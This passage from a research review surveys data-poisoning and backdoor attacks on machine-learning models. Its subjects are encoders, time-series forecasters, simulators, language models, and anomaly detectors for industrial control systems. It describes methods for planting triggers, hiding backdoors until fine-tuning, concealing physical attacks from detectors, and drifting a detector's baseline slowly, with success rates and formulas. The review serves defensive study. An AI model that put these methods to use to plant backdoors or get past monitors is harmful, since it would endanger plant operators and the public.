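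Retraining fewer layers gave some protection. With billboards at 18 lights, accuracy at those lights was 74% when Patel and colleagues retrained 21% of the parameters, 66% when they retrained 42%, and 62% when they retrained all of them. A frozen encoder therefore helps against downstream poison, because the network has less freedom to learn the false cue, but it does harm when the poison is upstream. A customer who trusts neither the encoder nor the data can't choose a setting that is safe against both kinds of poison.

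An attacker might do something similar in a factory by running a nearby fan only while the monitored pump is faulty. The fan's hum would enter the vibration recordings, and every label would still be correct. The experiment used only images from a simulated car, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

### When neither the encoder nor the data can be trusted

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined this harder problem in *Secure Transfer Learning*. They assumed a user who has the resources to train only the head, has no separate clean data, and doesn't know which part, if any, is poisoned. They tested four cases: poisoned encoders, poisoned fine-tuning data, the same trigger in both, and two independent attackers with two triggers. The experiments covered five attacks on encoders, seven on fine-tuning data and 14 existing defences, all with images.

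The existing defences look for signs that distinguish poison from clean data. Three of these signs work reasonably well when the user trains a whole network from scratch, but all three became unreliable when the user trained only the head.

Some detectors rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the network's features. This happens when the whole network is trained on the poisoned data. When the encoder is frozen, its features come from earlier training without the poison, and the poisoned examples stay mixed with the clean ones. In one test, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the images in one class, or about 2.5% of the training set, and the trigger worked 92% of the time. One detector found 72% of the poisoned images, but after their removal the trigger still worked 76% of the time. The most effective detector reduced the trigger's success rate to 59%, but it also discarded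 37% of the clean images.

Other defences rely on a network learning a backdoor faster than the real task, so they isolate the examples it learns first. With a good pre-trained encoder, the network learns both quickly. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, one such defence isolated the 392 easiest images, none of which was poisoned. It then made the network unlearn clean images, which reduced accuracy from 78% to 47%, and the trigger still worked in 65% of cases.

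The last group removes suspicious parts of the network. One method prunes the channels (sets of neurons that each compute one feature) that could most amplify a small change in the input. In networks trained from scratch, these tend to be the channels that react to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between amplification and reaction to the trigger in a poisoned encoder, and pruning reduced accuracy along with attack success.

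Their own defence, T-Core, searches for clean material instead of poison. It works in four stages:

1. Select the most typical 1% of each class. These examples must belong to the largest cluster of their class in every layer examined and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer.
2. Expand this seed. The defence trains the head on all the data while giving the trusted examples wrong labels on purpose, which damages what the head knows about clean data. The remaining examples with the largest errors are then very likely clean, and they join the trusted set.
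3. Find the useful channels of the encoder. The defence degrades the model, checks which channels help most to restore its performance on the trusted set, and resets the rest, about 10%.
4. Train the head and the reset channels on the trusted set, adding further examples in small batches. Stop at 90% of the data, since the last 10% is where poison is most likely to remain.

In 212 of 225 tests, the seed contained no poisoned images. The full defence brought attack success below 10% in each of the three main cases. The table shows results for one poisoned encoder with clean fine-tuning data.

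| New task | Training images | Accuracy before → after defence | Attack success before → after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | about 73,000 | 65% → 86% | 98% → 4% |
| Traffic signs | about 39,000 | 81% → 91% | 99.6% → 4% |
| Everyday objects | 5,000 | 77% → 55% | 99% → 4% |

Accuracy rose in the first two tasks partly because the defence retrains some of the encoder, which the undefended user did not do. It fell by 21 percentage points in the third task, which was the smallest. Zhang and colleagues name scarce data as the main limitation, and this would matter a great deal in a plant. If a company has 30 recordings of a rare fault, 1% of them is less than one recording. The method also assumes that most examples in each class are clean, which would no longer be true if an attacker added 40 false recordings of that fault.

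An attacker who knows the defence can also target its first stage. Zhang and colleagues designed a trigger that makes poisoned images resemble the most typical clean ones. The attack succeeded against the defence 6% of the time when the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, 21% with a limit of 12, and 93% with a limit of 16. This attacker had access to both the encoder and the data, which is more than most attackers would have.

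### A backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning

Buyers could test an encoder for backdoors on delivery. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to pass such a test. The released encoder reacts normally to the trigger, and the backdoor becomes active after the buyer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

Earlier attacks of this kind relied on frozen layers or on a close match between the old and new tasks. One succeeded 99% of the time with frozen layers and 0% when the buyer trained every layer. The new attack survives full fine-tuning. The attacker guesses the buyer's task, trains the encoder on similar data together with the backdoor, and then suppresses the visible behaviour. Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better when the encoder had learned the legitimate task well. They attribute this to the backdoor and the task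 depending on the same features, which fine-tuning tends to keep because they are useful for the task.

On a 45-class collection of aerial photographs, the trigger worked in 0.01% of cases before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, while accuracy on clean images was 93%. When the attacker had prepared with one collection of aerial photographs and the buyer used another, the trigger still turned 87% of eligible answers into the attacker's class, compared with 18% for the best older attack. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the buyer's training data, the rates were 72% for the new attack and 63% for the best older one. All these results are for the same network design, and the attack was weaker on two others.

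The attack fails when the new data looks too different from the data the attacker used to prepare it. An attacker who prepared with photographs of house numbers had a success rate of only 0.04% against a buyer who fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though both datasets had the same ten classes. By analogy, a backdoor prepared on one type of accelerometer might not survive a change to another, but a supplier that knows which machines and sensors its customers use could prepare the backdoor on similar data.

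Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, and six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or made the model much less useful. Pruning a fine-tuned network cut the trigger's success from 87% to 20%, but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the trigger's success to 48%. The seventh defence, which applies only to a type of model called CLIP, flagged all five poisoned CLIP models and reduced attack success to 2% with an accuracy of 95%.

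An acceptance test on the encoder alone is therefore weak evidence. A buyer would need to repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning, and could still miss poisoning. Of two standard detectors run on five fine-tuned models, one missed all five, and the other flagged only one and identified the wrong class. A supplier's signature on the file wouldn't rule out poisoning either, because it only verifies who issued the model.

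### Evidence from time series

Photographs are a poor substitute for vibration or pressure signals, and the closest published tests come from medicine. *BadTime* (2025), a paper on attacks against forecasting models, describes an attack it calls BackTransfer, which inserts backdoors into pre-trained time-series classifiers. The attack adds a triangular wave to the signal and changes the label, and the backdoor carries over to the downstream task. The name probably refers to work by Wang and colleagues, who attacked models that read electrocardiograms, the electrical signals of the heart.

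The attacker takes a public pre-trained model, alters it without access to its training data, and republishes it. Hospitals then adapt it to their own patients. A short wave in the heart signal acts as the trigger and makes the model classify an abnormal heartbeat as normal. To survive the hospital's training, the attack targets neurons that fine-tuning is unlikely to change much and that a defender is unlikely to prune. The altered model classified 97.2% of clean signals correctly, about as well as the genuine one. Against pruning or retraining, the improved attack raised the trigger's success rate by 27% to 56% on heart signals.

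In NIST's terms this is model poisoning, but the result for the customer is the same. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from a clean time-series classifier whose training data the attacker doesn't have. The attacker generates a substitute dataset, then continues training the model on that dataset and a poisoned copy of it. In tests on a public archive of time series, this added a backdoor while preserving accuracy on clean signals. An attacker could therefore tamper with a vendor's model file without seeing the vendor's recordings.

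Neither experiment involved industrial equipment. Moving to a new plant may alter a trigger more than moving to a new hospital does. If the supplier samples vibration 10,000 times per second and the customer samples it 5,000 times, a ripple that fills 100 readings in the supplier's data fills only 50 in the customer's. The shorter ripple may not activate the backdoor unless the attacker varied the trigger in advance, as with the patch on the robot's floor.

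### Poisoned simulators

A policy that first learns in a simulator can also be poisoned there, before it reaches the real machine. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021), by Xu, Wang and colleagues, studies an attacker who makes small changes to the dynamics of a training environment to steer a learner towards a chosen policy, without knowing how the learner works. Whether the poisoning survives transfer to the real machine depends on whether data from that machine can contradict what the policy learned in the simulator.

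In the two-speed pump example, a learner that overestimates the reward for fast speed corrects the error by running at that speed. The correction can take much longer if the error came from a tampered simulator, because simulated data is plentiful. Suppose the simulator gives a reward of 1.01 for fast speed instead of the true 0.80, and the learner gives real and simulated steps equal weight. After 1,000,000 simulated steps at fast speed, the learner would need about 50,000 real steps at that speed before its average fell below 1.00, the reward for normal speed. Engineers can shorten this by giving real data more weight.

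If the simulator instead exaggerates wear at normal speed and gives a reward of 0.79 there, the policy also chooses to run the pump fast. The reward on the real pump is then exactly the 0.80 that the simulator predicted, so the simulator looks accurate to the engineers. Comparing a simulator with the plant only under the conditions the policy chooses can therefore miss the tampering.

### Number or share?

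The experiment with the industrial arms did not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoning the fine-tuning data produced the same pattern.

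This is probably because the clean text never contained the trigger, so adding more of it didn't contradict the backdoor. The poisoned share of the data matters more when genuine records also carry the cue, as with the maintenance flag. The traffic lights are an intermediate case. No clean image contained an animal on a billboard, but every poisoned image also showed a real light that the network could learn from, and more billboards did more damage. A low poisoning rate therefore doesn't show that a large archive is safe from a rare trigger. The figure of 250 applies to text and can't be carried over to sensor recordings.

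The timing of the poisoning also matters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one experiment, they altered about 0.1% of the tokens, spread evenly over the training, to plant a backdoor that made the model repeat the text it received when a trigger appeared. The backdoor was present when training ended.

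Their other experiments measured forgetting. Including test questions and their answers four times in the training data raised the final score by only about one percentage point, while including them 144 times raised it by 19 points. The model had forgotten much of what it learned from the few repetitions. Artificial marks in the data were also easier to detect when they appeared late in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that recent data has a disproportionate influence on the finished model. This would favour an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning set over one who poisons the supplier's data. But the forgetting took place during a very long training run, and poison in the supplier's data has far less time to fade when a plant fine-tunes an encoder on a few thousand recordings.

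## What happens to industrial forecasters and attack detectors trained on poisoned data?

Forecasters and attack detectors can learn from the same stored sensor readings, and neither needs a person to label each reading. A forecaster learns to predict what the sensor recorded next, while a detector learns from a chosen period in which every record counts as normal. An attacker who can edit these readings can therefore change both the training examples and the answers the models learn from.

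Some detectors also retrain on data from daily operation. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, describes how an attacker can poison these detectors by faking the signals of corrupted sensors.

### How a trigger in past readings changes a forecast

To train a forecaster, engineers slide a window along the archive. With hourly data, the first example might use hours 1 to 96 as the input and hours 97 to 192 as the answer, and the next example starts an hour later. To plant a backdoor, an attacker picks some moments in the archive, writes a short trigger into the readings before each one, and overwrites the readings after it with a target pattern, such as a hump in demand. The model learns that the hump follows the trigger. Once the model is in use, anyone who can write the trigger into its latest readings can make it forecast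 a hump.

BackTime (Lin et al., 2024) was the first attack of this kind on models that forecast several related variables together. It writes the trigger into the last few readings of the variable the attacker wants to control, and the pattern starts immediately afterwards. It targeted forecasts of at most 12 steps.

*BadTime* extends the attack to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. Over such a long forecast, the influence of a short trigger fades, and the few poisoned readings are easily lost among thousands of clean ones. The researchers made three main changes to the poisoned data:

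- They split the trigger between the variables that most influence the target.
- They place each piece at the delay where its variable best predicts the target. If temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, the false temperature belongs several hours before the false demand.
- They poison two kinds of examples, those whose true future already resembles the hump and those whose true future resembles it least. With only the first kind, the model could attribute the hump to the conditions that normally precede one. In the second kind, only the trigger explains it.

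The attack in this study goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker also runs the training, as an outside computing provider might, and can give the poisoned examples more weight.

The researchers tested six model designs on seven public datasets. Four come from electricity transformers, and the others cover electricity use, weather and exchange rates. By default, they poisoned 10% of the training windows and altered 28 readings in each poisoned input, split between two variables. The table shows results for one model on hourly transformer data. Each figure is the average gap between the model's forecast and the attacker's target, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

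| Forecast length | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 hours | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 hours | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 hours | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

BackTime barely moved these forecasts, but its designers never intended it for such long ones. The model with the BadTime backdoor had an error of 0.435 on ordinary 96-hour forecasts and 0.508 on 720-hour ones. When the trigger was present, it therefore followed the attacker's hump at least as closely as it normally follows the truth. (The units are probably standard deviations, since researchers usually rescale such data.)

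Across all 42 combinations of model and dataset, the gap averaged 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime, while BadTime raised the error on clean inputs by only 0.7%. The paper also claims that the attack works with 1% of the data poisoned, but the figures above all come from tests with 10% poisoned.

Retraining the poisoned model on clean data worked well only when the owner had a lot of it. With 5% of the original training data, retraining removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect across three datasets. With half the data, it removed 86% to 95%, but an owner who could do that much training would have little reason to outsource it.

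In both attacks, the false pattern begins at the start of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a delay, which can differ between variables. In its example, someone inserts a trigger into road-traffic data at 18:00. The forecast then shows congestion on the side roads at 18:30, on the main highway at 19:00 and around the metro stations at 20:30.

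To achieve this, they give the program that generates triggers a bell-shaped curve centred on the intended start of the pattern. They also adjust how much each training window counts. Because windows overlap, one edited stretch of the archive appears in many of them, and some contain only part of it. The weight of a window is

$$\beta = \mathbb{1}[\text{whole trigger visible}] \times \frac{\text{visible steps of the pattern}}{\text{all steps of the pattern}} \times e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

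The first factor is 1 if the input contains the whole trigger and 0 otherwise. Δ*t* is the delay, and *λ* sets how quickly the weight falls as the delay grows, so long delays count less in training. Before this reduction, a window with the full trigger and six of the pattern's eight steps has a weight of 0.75.

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the whole training set but doesn't know which model the owner will train on it. On five datasets, they report that their attack places the false pattern more accurately than earlier attacks. According to *BadTime*, this attack is also limited to forecasts of at most 12 steps.

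### From a false forecast to a power network

A large forecasting error can be harmless if no decision depends on it at the time. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what false forecasts do to the operation of a local power network. In its simulation, a forecaster predicts a day of renewable generation in 15-minute steps, and an optimiser uses the forecast to plan the day's operation. The simulation then runs the plan against the generation that actually occurred.

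The attack first finds the part of the day when a forecasting error does the most damage. It then searches the archive for real stretches of data that would cause large losses if the forecaster predicted them wrongly, adjusts them slightly, and uses the result as the target pattern.

The experiments covered three tasks on four standard test networks, each with 13 to 123 connection points. The table gives averages over the four networks. The loss is the relative gap between the plan's result and the best possible result, so 0.185 presumably means 18.5% worse. For voltage control, the result combines wasted power with penalties for voltages outside the limits, while for the other tasks it is mainly operating cost.

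| Task | Loss, clean model | Loss, BadTime | Loss, Chen and colleagues | Voltage violations, clean → Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.599 | 0.873 | 0.12% → 0.80% |
| Scheduling of supply and storage | 0.013 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.07% → 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 0.031 | 0.199 | 0.278 | 0.14% → 0.48% |

BadTime, which targets only the forecast, caused about 65% to 80% of the extra loss. An attacker could therefore do considerable damage without studying how the network operates.

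In one simulated day on the 33-point network, the poisoned model forecast too much solar power. The plan based on this forecast left the batteries short of charge, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. The transformer setting and the capacitor banks, which control voltage and change slowly, stayed the same as with the clean forecast. If the network could not reduce car charging at short notice, the optimiser found no workable plan.

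These are the only losses to a physical operation measured in any of the forecasting studies, and they come from a simulator. The plan fixes the car-charging schedule and the main switching decisions a day ahead, whereas an operator who updated the forecast during the day could correct some of the error. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the model's design, but their method trains the forecaster together with the trigger, which requires control of the training. They don't report an overall poisoning rate.

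They also checked whether the false data was physically possible. BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced solar power at night or wind power that didn't match the wind speed, which a simple rule would catch. Their own attack produced almost no such errors.

### How many inputs must the attacker control?

Researchers make different assumptions about how much of a forecaster's data an attacker could reach, and mostly do not test them. The delayed attack assumes access to the entire training set, which fits cases where the owner downloads or buys the data. In *BadTime*, the attacker controls the training but can later write to only a few inputs, for example by tampering with smart meters. Chen and colleagues argue that households and outside vendors run much of the equipment on a local power network, so each vendor would see only its own data stream or forecasting model.

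This last assumption is hard to reconcile with their method, which tests how inputs affect the operator's plan and chooses the most harmful ones. A vendor that ran the whole forecaster might be able to do this if it could also query the plan, but a vendor that supplied only one data stream could not.

Their results suggest that an attacker doesn't need to control every input. On the task with car charging, poisoning one of the seven inputs produced a loss of 0.224, compared with 0.031 for a clean model. Poisoning two inputs raised the loss to 0.251 and poisoning three raised it to 0.278, but poisoning a fourth didn't increase it further. The attacker had picked the most damaging inputs, though, so someone who could reach only one particular meter might have less effect.

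### How an attack detector recognises an attack

Many attack detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It trains on normal operation and learns to rebuild normal readings well. The detector measures how badly the network rebuilds a new record of *n* readings:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a reading and *x̂<sub>i</sub>* the rebuilt value. The detector raises an alarm if this reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

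Suppose a detector reads a pump's speed and flow, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two are always equal in normal operation. A very simple network could keep only their average and use it for both rebuilt values. It rebuilds a record of 0.8 and 0.8 perfectly. If an attacker closes a valve and the flow drops to 0.2, the network rebuilds both values as the average, 0.5. The mean squared error is then 0.09, so a detector with a threshold of 0.01 raises an alarm.

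An attacker could add records to the training data in which the pump runs fast but flow is low. A network with more capacity would learn to rebuild those records too, and the closed valve would no longer cause an alarm. The attacker would have to know in advance what the sensors will show during the attack.

### Concealing attacks on a water network

Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, looked for a way to avoid that requirement. An attacker could learn the readings by carrying out the attack once, but the detector would probably detect it. The attacker could instead use an accurate simulator of the plant, but that is hard to build.

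They first tested whether the older kind of poisoning, which prepares for one attack, also hides others. They used the models and data of an earlier poisoning study and seven attacks on SWaT, a water treatment testbed in Singapore. Poisoning for one attack completely hid a different one in 26 of 42 pairs and failed in the other 16. Poisoning with very high tank levels hid all the other attacks, presumably because a detector that accepts an extreme level also accepts milder deviations.

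Their own method is a backdoor based on the on-off states of pumps and valves. They used BATADAL, a dataset based on a real water distribution network with seven tanks, eleven pumps and five valves. Twelve of its 43 channels record on-off states, and 4,008 of the 4,096 possible combinations never occur in the normal training data. The attacker writes one of these unused combinations into some of the normal records, leaving their sensor readings unchanged. The detector learns to treat records with this combination as normal. During a later physical attack, the attacker sends the detector the same false on-off states.

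Walita and colleagues tried four versions, with 2% to 20% of the training data poisoned. The table shows recall, the share of attack records that the detector flags. The first column of results averages recall over 14 attacks on the network, using the best settings found for each version. The second gives the range over ten training runs, measured on a separate set of attack records.

| Version of the attack | Mean recall, 14 attacks | Recall, ten training runs |
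|---|---|---|
| None (clean detector) | 0.58 | 0.999 (single figure) |
| Add altered copies of normal records | 0.45 | 0.49–0.65 |
| Alter existing records | 0.48 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Alter existing records, with an optimised combination | 0.19 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Alter only the states from one controller | 0.52 | 0.65–0.69 |

The paper's summary gives an average recall of 0.19 and a drop of 0.477, but these figures come from different tests. Average recall fell from 0.58 to 0.19 for the 14 attacks, while 0.477 matches the difference between 0.999 and 0.522, the ten-run average for the best version. The 0.477 drop is the better guide to what an attacker could expect, because the 0.19 figure depends on picking the best settings afterwards.

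Results also varied between the 14 attacks. The best version hid two completely, though the clean detector had flagged only about a third of their records. For another attack, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.07. Two others remained easy to detect, with recall of 0.83 and 0.84, down from 0.89. Recall is the share of an attack's records that the detector flags, so even at 0.07 it raised some alarms during the attack, and an operator might have responded to one.

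The backdoor also weakened the detector when the trigger was absent. On the original test data, recall fell from 0.597 to 0.465 with the optimised version, while accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%. An owner who checked only accuracy could miss the drop in recall, because most of the test records are normal.

The researchers didn't test the false on-off states they used as triggers on a clean detector. This matters little for the randomly chosen triggers, because a combination that never occurs in normal operation should make a clean detector more likely to raise an alarm. But the researchers found the optimised triggers with a method designed to evade detectors, so some of these triggers' success may come from evasion instead of poisoning.

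The version limited to one controller was much weaker, though it is the most realistic for an intruder with partial access. One controller had three pumps and only one unused combination to choose from.

### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Records of an attack can also end up in the normal training data by accident. An engineer may merge the wrong files, miss a label, or mark an attack as ending too early. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tests what happens to eleven detectors when this occurs, whether by accident or on purpose. The study used SWaT data with 449,919 records of 44 channels, of which 12% come from attacks. It compared three kinds of contamination:

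- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal training data.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise** leaves the number of records unchanged but adds small random errors to some of the normal ones.

The contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data. The researchers trained each detector three times in every setting, for 396 contaminated runs in total. They set the alarm thresholds with clean, labelled data and tested on clean data. The table shows each detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, after training on clean data and in its worst contaminated setting.

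| Detector | How it judges a record | Attack records missed, clean | F1, clean | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Rebuilds a sequence of 30 records | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | Compares how crowded its neighbourhood is | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Compares angles to nearby records | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AE | Rebuilds a single record | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| KNN | Measures distance to the fifth-nearest record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
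| SVM | Draws a boundary around normal records | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Rebuilds the record from a few linear combinations | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | Checks each channel against a histogram | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | Measures distance to clusters | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| IForest | Counts random splits needed to isolate it | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MCD | Measures distance from a robust average | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

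The most accurate detectors on clean data were often the most fragile. With 1% random injection, LOF's score fell to about 0.40, KNN's to 0.34, ABOD's to 0.31 and LSTM-AE's to 0.44. In their worst settings, LOF, KNN and ABOD each missed more than about 70% of attack records and scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that raised an alarm for every record in this data would score 0.22.

A few attack records in the training data are enough to defeat detectors that compare each record with its nearest neighbours, because later attack records then have a close match. PCA, SVM, HBOS and IForest summarise the data more broadly, so a small number of bad records changes them less. For example, each tree in IForest uses only 256 records, and at 1% contamination two or three of those come from attacks. IForest's broad summary also makes it miss 42% of attack records even when the training data is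 clean.

Similarity-targeted injection usually did less harm at low rates, but LOF, KNN and ABOD failed badly at 10%. Records near the overall average are not necessarily near the attacks the detector later has to find. Feature noise had little effect on any detector. The noise was small, at 15% of each channel's usual variation, and random errors tend to cancel out. Random noise does not test the effect of a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

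The test may exaggerate the damage from injection. The study split individual records randomly between training and testing, and SWaT stores a record every second. At 1% contamination, the training data can include about one in twenty of the recorded attack seconds. Many test records would then come from the same attack as an injected record, only a few seconds apart. The results therefore show how a detector performs on attacks partly included in its training data, and are weaker evidence of how it performs on new ones.

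The study trained and tested the LSTM-AE on continuous stretches of time, but the model's injected records came from the same random pool, so some of them probably belong to the test period.

Other parts of the design favour the owner. In a plant with a contaminated archive, the data for setting the thresholds would probably be contaminated too. The study also used no attack designed for a particular detector, so PCA's good result should not reassure owners who expect a skilled attacker. The paper cites 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that poisoning can distort PCA detectors. For accidental contamination, PCA and SVM offered the best compromise, and PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for LSTM-AE.

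Neither this study nor the one on the water network measured physical consequences. A missed attack record could correspond to an overflowing tank or to a pump that ran slightly fast for a second.

### Real incidents and fast16

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training data of an industrial model. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because nobody can tell from a false record alone whether someone planted it.

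Walita and colleagues cite two attacks in which the attackers had the necessary access, though neither targeted a learning system. The attack on the sewage system of Maroochy, Australia, is their example of an insider who could have altered training data. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is their example of an attack through the supply chain.

The fast16 malware, which corrupted engineering simulations, came closer to data poisoning because it falsified results that engineers relied on. Its density condition worked like a backdoor's trigger, leaving the results of any test below the limit unchanged. But fast16 changed the calculations directly, not through training, so removing it from the computer would stop the false results, while a poisoned model would need retraining.

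## Can slow poisoning be told apart from ordinary drift?

Most of the detectors in the previous section were trained once, on a stored archive. But plants change, so engineers often retrain their models on recent readings. An attacker who controls a sensor can use false readings to poison a model gradually through this retraining, without opening the archive. Each small false change can pass for normal ageing of the plant.

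### What drifts

Suppose a heat exchanger cools hot oil with water. A model predicts the temperature of the oil as it leaves, normally 70 °C, from the flows and the incoming temperatures.

In summer the cooling water is warmer, so the model's inputs change, but the same inputs still lead to the same outlet temperature. This is data drift in the narrow sense. Over several months, deposits build up on the exchanger's walls, so the same flows and incoming temperatures leave the oil warmer than before. Researchers usually call this change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept drift.

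Either kind of drift can make a model less accurate, but a model trained on several summers will cope with warm water. A model can get worse without anyone noticing if nobody measures the true outcome. Attack detectors are prone to this because real attacks are rare.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses "data drift" more broadly. Its examples include a change of units from miles to kilometres, a type of data new to the model, and a change in how inputs relate to outputs.

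False readings can imitate any of these. If someone makes the outlet thermometer read 3 °C too high, the records look as though deposits have built up. A false reading for the incoming water looks like a change in the weather.

### Why plants retrain

Worn pumps need more power for the same flow, and a new feedstock may burn or react differently. Recalibration changes the data even when the process stays the same. If a thermometer has been reading 1 °C low and a technician corrects it, every later reading is 1 °C higher than it would have been.

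*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites two cases where a model had to be retrained. Zizzo and colleagues compared data recorded at two times on the SWaT water treatment testbed and found that drift could make a detector trained on the older data useless. Pechenizkiy and colleagues retrained a model that predicts the mass flow in an industrial boiler because operators did not feed the boiler in a standard way.

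A sensible operator retraining a detector would leave out any readings that raised an alarm. This excludes large false readings but keeps those too small for the current model to flag. Each of these makes the next model slightly more tolerant, so the attacker can then use slightly larger false readings.

### A moving centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simple detector of this kind. In its basic form, it accepts any new point within a distance *r* of the mean of *n* stored points. It then adds the accepted point to the stored data, which moves the mean.

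An attacker can push the mean in one direction by always adding a point at the edge of the accepted region. If the detector keeps all its data, the first false point moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *m* false points the total movement is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+m}\right) \approx r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

To move the mean by a distance *D*, the attacker therefore needs about

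$$m \approx n\left(e^{D/r}-1\right)$$

points. If the detector instead drops an average point whenever it adds a new one, each false point moves the mean by *r*/*n*, and the attacker needs only

$$m \approx \frac{nD}{r}$$

For the outlet thermometer, the detector has a mean of 70 °C, a radius of 2 °C and 1,000 stored points. The attacker wants to move the mean to 76 °C, a distance of 3*r*. The first false reading, 72 °C, moves the mean only to 70.002 °C. The table shows how long the whole attack takes if the detector stores one reading an hour.

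| What happens to old data | False readings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The detector keeps everything | about 19,086 | 2.2 years |
| It drops an average point each time | 3,000 | 125 days |
| It drops the oldest point each time | about 1,670 | 70 days |

Many models use a sliding window, which drops the oldest point when a new one arrives. This lets an attacker shift the mean fastest, because the oldest readings are furthest behind it. Forgetting old data helps a model follow real drift but also makes it easier to mislead. A detector that kept all its data would be harder to mislead, but it would adapt very slowly to real deposits in the exchanger.

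*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* analyses the same type of detector and concludes that an attacker can easily subvert the basic method with a linear amount of data. Kloft and Laskov also found that outside constraints, such as the attacker controlling only part of the data, can strictly limit the attack.

The thermometer example shows how such a limit can work. Suppose that a share *p* of new readings is false, the genuine readings stay at 70 °C, and the detector drops an average point each time. False readings pull the mean up and genuine ones pull it back, until the two balance at a distance of

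$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,r$$

If 20% of readings are false, the mean stops after moving 0.5 °C, however long the attack lasts. If more than half are false, it moves further than *r*. Genuine readings then raise alarms, so the plant excludes them from training and they no longer limit how far the mean moves. The attacker can avoid these false alarms only by keeping the mean close to the true value.

Kloft and Laskov tested their protection on web traffic, where requests from honest users keep arriving. An attacker who controls a thermometer controls all its readings, so *p* is 100% and the limit disappears. Genuine information would have to come from elsewhere in the plant.

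### From resistance to working attacks

Industrial detectors are usually more complex than a single mean. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests slow poisoning on an autoencoder, which raises an alarm when it can't reconstruct its input accurately. The attacker falsifies readings at the sensor, so the controller and the detector receive the same false values. The attacker also knows the detector's weights and retraining schedule.

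They tried two ways of choosing the false readings. The interpolation method starts with readings halfway between normal ones and those planned for the final attack. If these raise an alarm, it takes a smaller step. Otherwise the detector trains on them and the next step starts from there. The other method works backwards through the training to calculate how changing the false readings would alter the model's weights. It then changes the readings in whichever direction makes the planned attack look most normal.

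The detector resisted all ten SWaT attacks that the researchers tested. Most used extreme values. On a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, one false water level reached 1.8 and the most extreme attack had a magnitude of 22.6. When the researchers weakened the attacks, they could hide four of them. Giving the detector two more related sensors stopped three of the four. The fourth had been below the alarm threshold even without poisoning, and neither poisoning method could hide it once the researchers halved the threshold.

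Kravchik and colleagues used the same two methods a year later and got very different results. The interpolation method hid all seven SWaT attacks they tried when the detector examined sequences of two readings, and six of the seven when it examined sequences of 30. Hiding an attack took between 1 and 39 false sequences, and the detector retrained after each one.

Their paper doesn't discuss the earlier result, but the two setups suggest some reasons for the difference:

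- **Milder attacks.** The 2020 study used the recorded attacks. The 2021 study had no record of the true readings during those attacks, so it re-created them by making similar changes to normal data. No reading changed by more than the full width of its normal range.
- **Fewer extreme cases.** The 2021 study left out three of the original ten attacks, including the most extreme one.
- **A different detector.** The researchers trained the later detector to a lower error.

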